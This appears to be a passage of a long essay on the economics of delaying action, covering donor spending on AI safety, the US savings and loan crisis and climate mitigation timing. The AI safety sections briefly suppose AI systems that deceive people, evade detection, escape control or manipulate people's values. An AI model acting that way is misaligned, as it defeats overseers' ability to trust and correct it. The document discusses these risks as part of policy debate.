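Donors also have to choose a rate of spending. Suppose a group of donors has a fixed sum and decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, while the rest earns a return. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task, will arrive at an unknown date. If the donors have funded enough research by then, they can spend the remaining money on other good things, but if not, everyone dies. Nobody knows in advance how much research is enough.

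In one numerical solution, the donors spend at most about 3% of their capital a year when the median date for AGI is around 2050. If the median date is only ten years away, they spend 5% a year in the first decade, then 1–2% a year if AGI has not appeared. If the median date is a century away, they spend nothing for 50 years and about 1% a year after that.

These rates are low partly because the model assigns value to any money left over after AGI arrives. In an earlier version that gave this money no value, the donors spent a much larger share each decade and sometimes spent everything. A donor who cares only about preventing catastrophe should therefore not treat 5% as an upper limit.

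In a more detailed model from 2022, a single funder with about $4 billion tries to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The funder can buy research or influence over how companies develop AI. Doubling research spending in a given year produces only about 23% more progress, so a last-minute rush is inefficient. As the funder becomes better prepared, the chance of success rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

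With these assumptions, the best schedule is usually to spend between 5% and 35% of the money a year until 2030. The rate is about 35% if the median date for AGI is 2030 and making it safe is hard, and about 12% if the median date is 2040 and the difficulty is moderate. Donors were spending an estimated 3% at most, so under the model they should spend more, although the benefit varies a great deal. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best schedule does 39% better in one case with a median date of 2030, but less than 2% better if AGI is expected around 2050 and making it safe is hard.

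The model also allows for a warning shortly before AGI arrives, after which the funder spends some of its savings quickly. Including this warning raises the best rate of spending before it, although one might expect it to favour saving. This result is doubtful, because a researcher who had modelled the same question differently reviewed the work and found that the value of spending after the warning depended on the units used for money. He thought the mistakes were large enough to make the model's figures unreliable. The model's developers replied that their main results assumed no spending after the warning, so this error did not affect those results.

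The same reviewer objected to treating donors as a single funder. A real donor has to consider how other donors and AI companies will respond, which can change the best time to spend. Saved money can also be lost. The builders' estimate of donors' total wealth included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022.

For AGI roughly a decade away, the best spending rate is 5% a year in the simple model and 25–35% in the detailed one. Their only shared result is that donors should generally spend faster if AGI is likely to arrive sooner. Neither model includes AI tools that make later research much cheaper. Adding such tools would strengthen the case for saving if donors still had time to use them.

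### Whether a late rush can replace early work

The economist Robin Hanson is the best-known advocate of waiting. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argues that people will know more about the problem later and that resources saved now will grow. He compares early AI safety work to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. He thinks building a research field makes sense only shortly before anyone needs it.

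Hanson accepts that an early start would be justified if a single AI system might suddenly become powerful enough to take over the world, because nobody could do much once that had begun. People in this debate call this scenario "foom". Someone who thought foom equally likely in any of the next 200 years would put the chance for next year at half a percent, which he agrees is high enough to act on. But he considers foom unlikely, because most innovation consists of many small improvements, and he expects to see concrete signs of trouble before it is too late.

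Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, replied to an earlier version of this argument in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* (2019). He argued that the problem is urgent even if AI improves gradually all over the world. Aligned systems may cost more to design and run, so they may never catch up if unaligned ones come first. AI systems could also control most of the economy within a few years, and property rights might not protect people from far more capable systems. Even if those rights held, a superintelligent system might manipulate people's beliefs and values.

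Hanson answered in the comments that solving problems mostly takes resources rather than time. He thought a few people should watch for signs of danger while everyone else saves for a later push. Dai replied that this advice makes little sense for researchers, because not working today doesn't create more researchers later. Donors can save money, but if many others start giving once the danger is obvious, it may be hard to find qualified people to fund with the extra money. Dai also thought that the safest approaches to alignment might depend on philosophical problems that could take a century to solve, in which case starting after a clear ten-year warning would be hopeless. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much and expected most of the useful work to come once people could study real systems.

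Another commenter used Hanson's own premise to argue for early spending. If gradual progress would give enough warning to attract far more money, today's donors should concentrate on the scenario in which progress is sudden, since later donors will be too late to help with it.

Part of Hanson's case assumed that AI was a long way off. In 2019 he put human-level AI at least a century away. He also offered to bet against a forecast that gave a 15% chance of human labour becoming obsolete within ten years. By March 2026, Ord considered it debatable whether the best existing systems already counted as AGI. The comparison with the year 1000 is therefore much weaker now. People still disagree about whether money can make up for lost time.

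Several commenters on Dai's post doubted that it can. One pointed out that fifty Einsteins would not have discovered general relativity fifty times as fast. Another guessed that in software development, output grows only with the logarithm of the number of programmers. The same commenter added that more money does help if the solution is a single breakthrough that a small team could make, because many teams working separately would each have a chance of finding it.

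Suppose instead that two years of the four-year computing job consist of steps that a faster computer cannot speed up, such as deciding what to calculate. The remaining two years of computation are below the 26-month threshold, so delaying the project would not help. The team should do the slow steps first and then buy a computer, which by then will be about 2.5 times as fast. The team will finish after 2.8 years, sooner than the 3.5 years needed for the original job with the best possible wait. In this case, expecting a better tool is a reason to start early on the work that the tool cannot do.

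The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a similar argument in *"Endgame Safety" for AGI*. By "endgame safety" he means the work left until just before, or even after, people have AI that could escape control and cause a catastrophe. He agrees that some work has to wait until then, such as checking AGI's source code for bugs, which nobody can do before the code exists. But he rejects the idea that, because researchers will know more by then, donors should save their resources for this period.

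Byrnes argues that researchers in the endgame would be short of time because someone less careful might deploy a dangerous system if they did not act soon. They could hire only so many good people quickly, and new recruits would need training. Conceptual research may take years however many people work on it, and persuading others to accept its results may take years more. If the research showed that the whole approach to building AI was wrong, it might be too late to start again, whereas earlier findings could still influence which approach developers choose.

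Byrnes also warns that researchers may see a problem without being able to solve it. They might have an AI system that reliably deceives people and not know how to stop the deception, and a hurried fix might only make it harder to detect. This is an answer to Ord's point about nearsightedness as well as to Hanson, since better information that arrives late is of limited use to people without time to act on it.

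Automated research is the main challenge to this argument. If AI systems could do years of conceptual work in weeks, much of the delay that Byrnes describes would disappear. A commenter on his post suggested that the endgame might go better if it came sooner. If one of the three leading developers were devoted to safety, perhaps a third of automated research would go to alignment. Two years later, the share might fall to an eighth if there were more developers and most of them were less careful. The commenter acknowledged that this assumes the systems can produce new theoretical insights without becoming dangerous. Even then, people would need time to understand and agree on the results. A proposal that foundations pay for AI computation instead of researchers faces the same difficulty.

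### Whether donors face moral hazard

A donor would bear only a tiny fraction of the loss from a global catastrophe, far less than the 5% share that made the developer in the worked example careless. A purely selfish donor with so small a share would not pay for safety research at all. Donors give because they care about losses to other people, so their own share of the loss does not predict their behavior well.

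A donor who waits usually does not shift a loss to anyone else either. The donor did not create the danger, and saving the money does not let the donor do anything risky. If the money remains set aside for safety, the donor gains nothing by spending it later. Two other problems can still arise that are not moral hazard. A donor may wait too long out of over-optimism, and donors as a whole may give too little, since each can rely on others to pay for something that benefits everyone.

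Delay creates a moral hazard if the donor can benefit from it. A wealthy person who only intends to give keeps control of the money and may change their mind. The managers of a foundation may prefer a large endowment because it secures their jobs, and the founder may be unable to tell whether the managers are waiting for good reasons. Donors who keep their money in AI company shares while they wait profit from the rapid development that makes safety work urgent. A legally binding commitment to spend the money on safety would prevent donors from changing their minds, but it would not solve the other two problems.

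Researchers may have the opposite bias. Hanson told Dai that people in most fields call for more funding for their own work, so outsiders should be sceptical when safety researchers say the money is needed now. Dai answered that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, could earn more in other work and was paying for other people's alignment research. Dai was not employed in the field. Dai admitted that these examples do not rule out bias, but they make financial self-interest a weaker explanation.

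Even a donor with no conflict of interest cannot hold back a dangerous system, because the developer decides whether to deploy it. This makes waiting riskier. A donor who cares about everyone should therefore use the higher of the worked example's two thresholds for waiting, 0.72 rather than 0.54, unless there is good reason to expect the developer to hold a dangerous system back.

Hanson's case for waiting also depends on how developers will behave. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he argues that a company that loses control of an AI system mostly harms itself, much as it would if its managers stopped obeying its owners. Where bystanders could be hurt, as with cars and planes, he considers liability insurance sufficient. If he is right, developers have good reason to take care, and donors can safely leave much of the work until later. But insurance cannot compensate anyone for human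 extinction, and liability is a weak deterrent for a company that could not pay the damages.

Donors could also create moral hazard in developers. If a foundation promised a large fund for safety research in the final years before AGI, a company might spend less on safety because it expected the foundation to pay. The people who built the 2022 spending model were fairly sure that outside safety work was not already leading companies to put more effort into capabilities. But this was a guess, and donors were then spending very little compared with what they might one day promise.

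## Insured banks that waited for recovery: the US savings and loan crisis

Unlike most donors, the insolvent lenders in the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s could pass the cost of waiting to others. They and their regulators waited for conditions to improve, and taxpayers covered most of the losses. This was moral hazard in the original insurance sense, and economists could test for it using records from hundreds of institutions.

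### How the lenders became insolvent

Savings and loan associations, also called thrifts, took deposits from households and lent the money to home buyers. Depositors could withdraw at short notice, but the mortgages ran for decades. Federal agencies had required thrifts to offer only fixed-rate mortgages, as the economist Padma Sharma explains in *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard* (2022). When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned.

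The mortgages also lost value. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, part of an official history by the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, gives the example of a $100,000 mortgage paying 8%. Once rates had risen, a buyer might pay only $80,000 for it, but the thrift still owed its depositors $100,000. Thrifts lost $8.7 billion in 1981 and 1982 combined. By the end of 1982, 415 of them, with assets of $220 billion, were insolvent. Public policy had pushed thrifts into the mismatch, so moral hazard is not needed to explain these first losses.

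An insolvent company normally can't borrow, but insolvent thrifts could because a government insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), guaranteed their deposits. In 1980 Congress raised the limit on this guarantee from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. Depositors below the limit had no reason to check whether their thrift was sound. The insurer traditionally charged a yearly premium of one-twelfth of 1% of deposits, or about 83 cents per $1,000, according to *The FSLIC*, a Cato Institute article. Risky thrifts paid the same rate as safe ones.

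### Why an insolvent owner bets

Suppose a thrift owes its depositors 100 and has assets worth 95. If the insurer closes it today, the owners get nothing and the insurer loses 5. The owners could instead make a speculative property loan that has a 30% chance of gaining 20 and a 70% chance of losing 20. On average the loan loses 8, so nobody would make it with their own money.

If the loan succeeds, the assets rise to 115 and the owners keep 15. If it fails, the assets fall to 75 and the insurer loses 25. The bet raises the expected value of the owners' stake from zero to 4.5 and the insurer's expected loss from 5 to 17.5.

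Owners with more of their own money in the thrift judge the same loan differently. The table shows the expected results for thrifts that each owe depositors 100.

| Owners' capital | Owners' stake without the bet | Owners' stake with the bet | Insurer's loss without the bet | Insurer's loss with the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
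| 25 | 25 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, owners take the bet if their capital is below about 8.6, so even a solvent thrift can have too little capital to make its owners careful. Economists call the insolvent owner's strategy "gambling for resurrection". It works only while the thrift stays open, so the owners benefit from any delay in closing it.

### Regulators who also waited

The Federal Home Loan Bank Board both regulated thrifts and ran their insurer. A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the insurer had $6.3 billion. Many officials said the insolvencies existed only "on paper" and would disappear when interest rates returned to normal. The Reagan administration also opposed spending cash on the problem and did not want to alarm the public by closing many thrifts.

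The Board therefore chose forbearance, letting weak institutions stay open without enforcing the usual rules. It cut the minimum capital from 5% of insured deposits to 3% by January 1982. Thrifts that sold mortgages at a loss could spread the loss over ten years in their accounts. A thrift that took over an insolvent rival could record the rival's shortfall as an asset, called goodwill, and write it off over up to 40 years. Congress meanwhile let thrifts lend property developers the full appraised value of a project. According to the FDIC, the owners of a new thrift could put in $2 million and reach $1.3 billion in assets within a year.

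Interest rates did fall, and by 1983 many traditional thrifts were profitable again. But insolvent thrifts still held 35% of the industry's assets, regulators had let them grow, and many owners had used the wait for recovery to take new risks. The industry grew by 56% between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, and much of the new money went into commercial property. When property values collapsed, these loans caused a second, larger wave of failures.

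### Why nobody ended the delay

In *Dangers of Capital Forbearance* (1987), the economist Edward Kane used the word "zombies" for insolvent thrifts that stayed open. In *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail* (1989), he explained why officials tolerated them. An official who reveals a large hidden loss takes the blame and has to find the money, whereas one who keeps it hidden may move to a better job before anyone notices.

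Kane's evidence came from funds in Ohio and Maryland that insured state-chartered thrifts. In 1980, when losses were still small, Ohio's examiners discovered that Home State Savings Bank had lent heavily to a dubious securities firm, and they recommended strong, immediate action. Successive heads of the state regulator left the problem to their successors, while the insurance fund approved every dividend the bank requested. Home State failed in 1985, mainly because it lost $145 million on this lending. The examiners' warnings rule out simple ignorance as the reason for inaction, but they do not prove that regulators were worried about their careers.

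At the federal level, taxpayers relied on Congress to protect their money, Congress relied on the Board, and the Board was supposed to control the thrifts. In *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle* (1991), Thomas Romer and Barry Weingast put most of the responsibility for the delay in 1985–87 on Congress. Nearly every congressional district had a thrift, and members of Congress often intervened for local businesses in trouble with a regulator. Taxpayers had far more at stake in total, but few were paying attention. Even healthy thrifts wanted only a modest increase in the insurer's funds, because they expected to pay for it.

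The Board eventually asked for more money for examinations in 1985, but the White House budget office refused. Between 1982 and 1984, the number of examiners and supervisors had fallen from 1,379 to 1,337, while thrifts' assets had grown from $686 billion to $978 billion. In October 1985 the Board's chairman, Edwin Gray, said that the insurer needed about $15 billion. Congress provided $10.8 billion nearly two years later, when the estimated size of the problem had reached $50 billion.

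Edward Kane and Min-Teh Yu tried to measure what this waiting cost in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost …* (1994). They found that the insurer's cost from delay rose on average between 1985 and 1989, though not every year.

### The final bill

Curry and Shibut (2000), in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, counted 1,043 thrifts that failed between 1986 and 1995, with total assets of $519 billion. The failures cost $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion (81%) and the thrift industry paid $29.1 billion. Much of the industry's share came from insurance premiums and other levies, so careful thrifts helped pay for the failures of reckless ones.

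Comparing this bill with the $25 billion estimate for 1983 exaggerates the cost of delay, because interest alone would have roughly doubled the earlier sum by 1993. In *Looting*, Akerlof and Romer (1993) made a fairer comparison. They estimated that the industry would have lost just under $60 billion in 1993 dollars if all thrifts had behaved like the depositor-owned ones, which were more cautious. The actual cost on the same basis was about $140 billion.

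### Owners who profited from failure

Akerlof and Romer also doubted that gambling explained the worst cases. A gambler wants the bet to pay off, so has reason to check that borrowers can repay. Some thrifts did not even require loan applications. Akerlof and Romer argued that the owners of these thrifts were looting them by taking out as much money as possible and leaving the debts to the insurer.

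Suppose a thrift is worth 3, but its accounts look healthy enough for the owner to take out 8 in dividends. The owner does best to borrow from insured depositors, take the 8 and let the thrift fail, even if this costs other people 50. Looting becomes attractive whenever the owner can take out more than the thrift is really worth.

Loans to property developers made this possible. The FDIC gives the example of a developer who needs $1 million for two years. The thrift lends $1.28 million and uses the extra $280,000 to pay itself the interest and fees. It can report a profit even though the developer has paid nothing, and the loan cannot go into default for two years. Owners could then pay themselves dividends and high salaries out of these fictitious profits.

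Thrifts that government investigators suspected of fraud cost about $54 billion to resolve. Akerlof and Romer considered this only a rough guide to the cost of looting, because it included losses from gambling and perhaps from the 1970s but left out looting that investigators had missed. Prosecutors can punish looting as a crime in many cases. But looting, like gambling, depended on the deposit guarantee, since uninsured depositors would have had good reason to stop supplying the money.

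### Separating moral hazard from bad luck

Some losses would have happened anyway. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, which brought down property prices in the Southwest. By the end of 1987, unprofitable thrifts in Texas accounted for 62% of the industry's losses nationwide. Changes in tax law first encouraged commercial building and then made it less attractive. Many thrift managers also had little experience lending to developers.

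Hoping for lower interest rates was also reasonable, but the market value of a thrift's mortgages already reflected that hope. Suppose the insolvent thrift in the example takes no new risks, and its assets of 95 are equally likely to rise to 103 or fall to 87. Closing it now costs the insurer 5. Waiting costs the insurer nothing if the assets rise and 13 if they fall, for an average of 6.5. The extra 1.5 goes to the owners on average, because they keep the gain if rates fall. Kane argued that an insurer that agrees to wait should get something in return, such as a right to share in the recovery.

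Waiting could still make sense if closing many institutions at once would have been costly, as long as someone controlled their risks in the meantime. The FDIC did this with mutual savings banks, which had similar mortgages and similar losses. It closed or rescued some, restricted what the others could do, and waited for rates to fall. This cost about $7 billion between 1981 and 1986. Savings banks had a quarter of the thrifts' assets, so Akerlof and Romer estimated that the same policy might have resolved the thrift crisis for about $28 billion. This assumes that thrifts would have responded as savings banks did, but it suggests that waiting did much less damage when the regulator also restrained the institutions.

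Comparing thrifts with different incentives helps to separate moral hazard from shared bad luck. Shareholders owned stock thrifts and could keep the profits from a successful gamble. Depositors owned mutuals, whose managers could not easily take such profits and risked losing their jobs if the thrift failed. Between 1983 and 1988, 26.8% of stock thrifts failed, compared with 8.1% of mutuals.

Risk-loving people might have preferred to own stock thrifts, which would be adverse selection. *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry* (Esty, 1997) therefore looked at mutuals that became stock thrifts, and found that they then invested more in risky assets. Esty's companion article, *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting …*, compared two thrifts that had been similar before 1983. One took greater risks only after converting to stock ownership. It failed,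 but its controlling shareholders still received large payments. Changes within the same institution are better evidence of moral hazard than a comparison of failure rates, though owners may have converted because they already planned to take more risk.

Deposit rates provide further evidence. Elijah Brewer and Thomas Mondschean, in a study cited by the FDIC, found that the extra interest a thrift paid was related to its capital and its riskiness, even on fully insured deposits, where depositors needed no compensation for risk. They concluded that insolvent thrifts with nothing to lose were bidding for money to gamble with. In Texas, this competition forced even sound banks to pay about half a percentage point more for deposits.

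Expecting a government rescue can also encourage risk-taking. Until 1989, the insurer sometimes gave a failed thrift money to stay open. The agency that replaced it could initially only close or sell failed thrifts. Sharma found that after this change, stock thrifts moved towards safer assets compared with mutuals. She estimated that they would otherwise have lent another $2.14 billion and held $4.5 billion less in securities. Other rules also changed in 1989, and her comparison removes their effects only if they affected both kinds of thrift equally.

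Sharma notes that an owner who expects to be rescued in a general crisis may take more care to preserve a profitable business, as long as the government rescues only victims of the crisis and lets badly managed firms fail. The insurer did not reliably tell the two apart.

The evidence on capital is less clear than the arithmetic suggests. In Sharma's data, mutuals with more capital took less risk, but after 1989 stock thrifts with more capital took slightly more. Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger (2025), in *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*, found that small thrifts with less capital were more likely to fail in 2007–13, but that could simply mean they had less money to absorb losses. Stock thrifts and mutuals again differed in those years, with failure rates of 11.5% and 2.3%. A gap remained after allowing for local economic conditions and the thrifts'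 finances.

### Changing the owner's choice

Congress raised capital requirements in 1989 and began to phase out goodwill as capital. In the example, owners with capital of 10 refuse the bet because they would bear too much of the loss. Only real capital has this effect, because owners lose nothing when goodwill disappears. Withdrawing goodwill was expensive, since regulators had promised favourable accounting to firms that took over insolvent thrifts. The Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that the government had broken its contracts. Curry and Shibut report that 141 acquirers had sued by July 2000.

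The 1989 law also raised insurance premiums, but the Los Angeles Times' *S&L Regulatory System Still Flawed* complained that year that safe and risky thrifts alike would pay more. In 1991 Congress introduced premiums based on risk, which make owners pay for some of the risk to the insurer. If the thrift in the example has capital of 5, a charge of more than about 8.3 for making the risky loan would deter its owners. At an insolvent thrift the charge would have to reach 15, because the owners would be paying it with money that already belonged to someone else.

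The 1991 law requires regulators to step in as capital falls, and generally to close an institution whose tangible capital has fallen to 2% of its assets. Early closure stops owners from gambling with nothing of their own at stake, and gives regulators less freedom to leave a problem to their successors. However, owners in the example would still take the bet with capital between 2 and 8.6, so the closure rule needs a higher capital requirement alongside it. The insurer must also have enough money to pay depositors. In 1983 the thrifts' insurer had $6.3 billion in reserves and faced a bill of $25 billion, so it could not have followed such a rule without more money from Congress.

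## Postponing emission cuts until cleaner technology arrives

An insolvent thrift's owners gained from delay mainly at the insurer's expense. Governments that postpone cuts in carbon dioxide have a better argument for waiting, because avoiding a tonne of emissions may cost much less in twenty years than it does today. But if the cheaper technology doesn't arrive, many of the people who suffer will have been too young to have a say in the decision, or not yet born. The same delay can therefore have a good economic justification and still shift the risk onto other people.

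### The case for cutting later

In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments agreed to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but did not say what that level was. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, drew up illustrative paths towards several possible ceilings on carbon dioxide, without assessing whether the world economy could realistically follow them. In *Economic and environmental choices in the stabilization of atmospheric CO2 concentrations* (1996), Wigley, Richels and Edmonds proposed paths to the same ceilings with higher emissions at first and deeper cuts later.

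Their central path leads to a carbon dioxide concentration of 550 parts per million, about twice the pre-industrial level. Annual emissions rise from roughly 25 billion tonnes to roughly 40 billion over some 40 years, then fall. This delay is possible because a ceiling on concentration mainly limits total emissions over many decades, so avoiding a tonne later can make up for emitting one now.

Avoiding a tonne of emissions costs less later for several reasons. Power stations, factories and houses last for decades and are expensive to scrap early, but a government that waits can have them replaced with something cleaner when they wear out. Technical progress also lowers the price of alternatives to fossil fuels. Finally, oceans and plants gradually absorb part of the carbon dioxide that people emit, and they have longer to absorb what is emitted early, so a path with early emissions can include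 slightly more in total.

The remaining reason is discounting. Money not spent on cuts can earn a return in the meantime. In the workshop proceedings *Climate Change* (Nakićenović, Nordhaus and colleagues, 1996), Richels and three co-authors describe a cut that costs $100 whenever it happens. If investments return 5% a year, $31 invested in 1996 will pay for the cut in 2020.

The $31 does this only if somebody invests it and leaves it alone. A generation that spends the money leaves later generations to pay for the cuts. Even if ordinary investment makes those generations richer and the cuts easier to afford, the people who inherit the wealth may not be the ones whose homes flood, and nothing obliges them to pay. Grubb, in the same volume, adds that discounting applies to climate damage as well, and delay brings that damage closer while postponing the cost of cuts.

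Richels and his co-authors warned that these arguments did not justify deferring cuts indefinitely, and the cost reductions they expected depended on a sustained commitment to research. They suggested formal plans, periodic reviews and milestones for new technology to keep countries on a credible path towards the cuts they had put off. According to Lecocq, Hourcade and Ha Duong (1998), many readers took the *Nature* article by Wigley and his colleagues as advice to do nothing, despite the warnings in it.

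### Slow change and an unknown ceiling

Grubb saw old equipment as a reason to start cutting emissions early, because some of it wears out every year and each replacement is a chance to build something cleaner. A country that waits keeps building the old kind. He calculated that on the 550 path, the world would install at least as much new fossil-fuel equipment over the next few decades as it already had, and would then have to replace what it had added.

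Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, put a price on changing course quickly. In their model, the cost of cuts in any year is proportional to

*x*² + *D*²*A*²,

where *x* is the fraction of emissions cut, *A* is the increase in *x* since the year before, and *D* is the time in years that the energy system takes to change. The first term is the lasting cost of lower emissions and the second is the cost of the transition. Phasing in a 40% cut evenly over 40 years means raising *x* by 0.01 a year. Doing it in 20 years means raising *x* by 0.02 a year, which quadruples the transition cost in each year and doubles the total, before discounting.

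Earlier models behaved as if *D* were about 20 years, a reasonable average for cars, appliances and power stations. Ha-Duong and colleagues thought 40 to 60 years more realistic, because roads, buildings and whole towns also determine how much fuel people burn. With *D* at 50 years and a discount rate of 3% (5% for the ceiling of 650), they obtained these results:

| Ceiling (parts per million) | Best cut in emissions by 2020 | Added cost of starting in 2020 instead of 1997 |
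|---|---|---|
| 450 | 24% | 70% |
| 550 | 7% | 10% |
| 650 | 3% | 4% |
| Unknown until 2020 | 14% | – |
| Unknown until 2035 | 21% | – |

If everyone knew that 550 was the right ceiling, waiting would cost little, much as Wigley and colleagues had argued. In the last two rows, 450, 550 and 650 are equally likely. The best cut by 2020 is then 14%, which is more than the 11% average of the best cuts for each known ceiling, because cutting too little and then having to meet 450 costs far more than cutting too much for 650. The result is weaker if the energy system changes faster. With *D* at 20 years, a late start on the 450 path adds 25% to the cost instead of 70%.

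This is an option-value argument for acting early. A planner who may need the lowest ceiling has to cut emissions soon enough to keep it within reach, just as one who may want to keep the valley must not flood it. The IPCC's *Progress since the Second Assessment Report on Decision Analytical Frameworks* points out that the model requires the world to meet the final ceiling at any cost. A planner willing to settle for 500 if 450 proved too expensive would have less reason to cut early.

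In the worked example, inertia corresponds to a higher cost of holding back. If that cost doubled from 150 to 300, a developer that bore every loss would need a chance of success above 0.70 for waiting to make sense, up from 0.54. Grubb also doubted that governments could or would hold back after putting off action for decades, because a late and rapid change of direction would put whole industries out of work.

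### Technology that improves because people use it

The astronomers could wait for a faster computer because other customers kept the computer industry going. If every government waits for cheap clean energy, there may be no other customers. Economists call the improvement that comes from making and using a product "learning by doing". Grubb's example is wind power, whose cost fell by two-thirds in the 1980s after California created an artificial market for it. A technology without a market can go without improvement for decades. Engineers in Central Europe developed refrigerators that used hydrocarbons in the 1930s, but interest faded once CFC refrigerators took over and revived only when governments began phasing out CFCs.

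Grübler and Messner (1998), in *Technological change and the timing of mitigation measures*, used their own energy model and obtained almost the same emissions up to 2030 as Wigley and colleagues, but only by assuming a 7% discount rate and technology that never improved. With a lower discount rate, or with technology that improved through investment and use, early emissions were somewhat lower. The difference was small, but they drew the opposite conclusion about policy, arguing that cheap technology would not be ready for the steep cuts later in the century unless somebody paid for research and demonstration projects now. They also noted that experience can be lost. Lockheed built 41 TriStar airliners in 1974 but only six in 1977, and the workers it laid off took much of what they had learned with them.

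Learning by doing, the progress that comes from using a technology, does not always favour early cuts. The IPCC's *Critical Factors Affecting the Timing of Emissions Reductions* cites work by Goulder and Mathai, who found that progress from laboratory research favours cutting later. Learning by doing makes later cuts cheaper, but it also gives early cuts extra value as practice. Schwoon and Tol added inertia to a model of learning by doing and found that the learning had a small and perhaps even negative effect on early cuts.

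The case for early investment is therefore stronger than the case for large early cuts. Like the early work in the developer example, investment makes the awaited technology more likely to arrive. A government that cuts emissions only a little but invests heavily in clean technology may be waiting responsibly. If it doesn't invest either, it is relying on progress that others will have to pay for.

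### Counting on carbon removal

By the time of the 2015 Paris Agreement, which aims to keep warming well below 2°C, many scenarios relied on more speculative technology to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Anderson and Peters (2016), writing in *Science*, examined 76 scenarios with at least a 66% chance of staying below 2°C. Under these scenarios, the world could emit another 600 to 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide before temperatures peaked. In many of them, the amount removed was comparable to the amount the world could still emit.

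Most of the removal came from bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), which involves growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. The scenarios typically needed one to two times the area of India to grow the plants, yet only one large demonstration facility existed. Anderson and Peters attributed the reliance on BECCS to the models, which often assume perfect knowledge of future technology and give less weight to future costs. In the terms of the worked example, such a model sets *p* to 1.

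Meanwhile, emissions had risen in two decades to about 40 billion tonnes a year, roughly the peak that the 1996 path allowed only after four decades, in the mid-2030s.

Anderson and Peters wrote that if carbon removal worked as the models assumed, weaker near-term cuts would probably lead to only a small and temporary overshoot of the Paris goals. If it failed, warming could approach 4°C, and poor communities with low emissions would suffer most. They supported research on removal and possibly its use, but wanted governments to plan their cuts as though it would not work at scale. They called doing otherwise "a moral hazard par excellence".

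*The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) reports that people now remove about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, equal to 5% of emissions. Established methods, mainly planting and regrowing forests, account for 99.9% of this. Newer methods, including BECCS, remove only about 2 million tonnes a year. In scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with very ambitious emission cuts, newer methods remove 70 million tonnes a year in 2030, and total removal reaches 8.75 billion tonnes a year in 2050.

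The newer methods have been growing by about 40% a year, similar to successful technologies such as solar power. At that rate, they would remove about 11 million tonnes in 2030. The projects in operation or under construction would remove 8.4 million, and even that may be optimistic, because *Current levels of CDR* (Smith, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) found that actual increases in recent years had reached only 20% of projected capacity.

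BECCS has done particularly badly. It removed an estimated 0.51 million tonnes of CO2 in 2025, down from 0.61 million in 2023, partly because a plant in Illinois stopped injecting CO2 for 11 months after fluid moved in its storage reservoir. The 2025 total offsets about six minutes of global emissions. Many of the scenarios that Anderson and Peters criticised had BECCS operating at large scale by 2030.

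Carbon removal could still grow fast enough. Edwards and colleagues describe the necessary growth as very fast but not unprecedented. That growth depends on buyers, because companies learn by building plants and will build them only if they expect to sell the removals. Microsoft has bought 82% of the credits for newer removal methods and recently adjusted the pace of its purchases.

A government that waits for carbon removal also needs more of it every year, whereas the computing team's calculation stayed the same size however long the team waited. According to Edwards and colleagues, a ten-year delay in emission cuts would raise peak temperatures and significantly increase the total removal needed.

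The world can no longer meet the 1.5°C target by following Anderson and Peters's advice to plan without carbon removal. Scientists expect warming to pass 1.5°C within the next decade, so meeting the target will require removing enough carbon dioxide to bring temperatures back down, as Carbon Brief's *The current state of carbon dioxide removal around the world* explains. Even so, emission cuts provide at least 80% of the effort to reach net zero in the cost-effective scenarios that meet the Paris goals.

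### Whether moral hazard is the right term

Critics of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, likewise fear that the prospect of using it weakens efforts to cut emissions. Some researchers share the worry but reject the term "moral hazard", and others doubt that the effect exists.

Lackner (2016), in *The promise of negative emissions*, replied that Anderson and Peters had provided no evidence that faith in removal had delayed cuts. Geoengineering Monitor, a website critical of these technologies, recounts the exchange that followed. Removal's defenders compared it to a life preserver thrown to a drowning person, worth trying even if it might fail. Anderson and Peters answered that relying on removal was more like letting someone jump into a torrent on the promise of a rescue device that did not yet exist. Both comparisons are fair, but they apply to different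 decisions. The first supports developing the technology, which Anderson and Peters also favoured, and the second concerns what people do before they have it.

The evidence on geoengineering is also disputed. In *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?*, Lin drew on studies of insurance, risk-taking and psychology and found it likely that geoengineering would undermine mainstream climate strategies. In *A Critical Examination of the Climate Engineering Moral Hazard and Risk Compensation*, Reynolds (2015) judged the evidence inconclusive and thought the reverse might happen. Reynolds also argued that cutting emissions less could be beneficial if geoengineering provided a good substitute. That is sound economics if the substitute works, but if people cut less in expectation of a substitute that never arrives, the only result is more warming.

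The philosopher Benjamin Hale criticised the moral hazard charge in a 2010 talk, *Moral Hazards and Geoengineering*, and again in a 2012 chapter, *The World that Would Have Been*. The talk listed 15 versions of the argument and found that each needed a separate moral premise. For example, someone who objects that geoengineering would let people go on burning fossil fuels has to explain why burning them is wrong once technology has removed the harm. This is a much stronger objection to critics who simply dislike technical fixes than to Anderson and Peters, who complain that the harm may remain and fall on people who did little to cause it.

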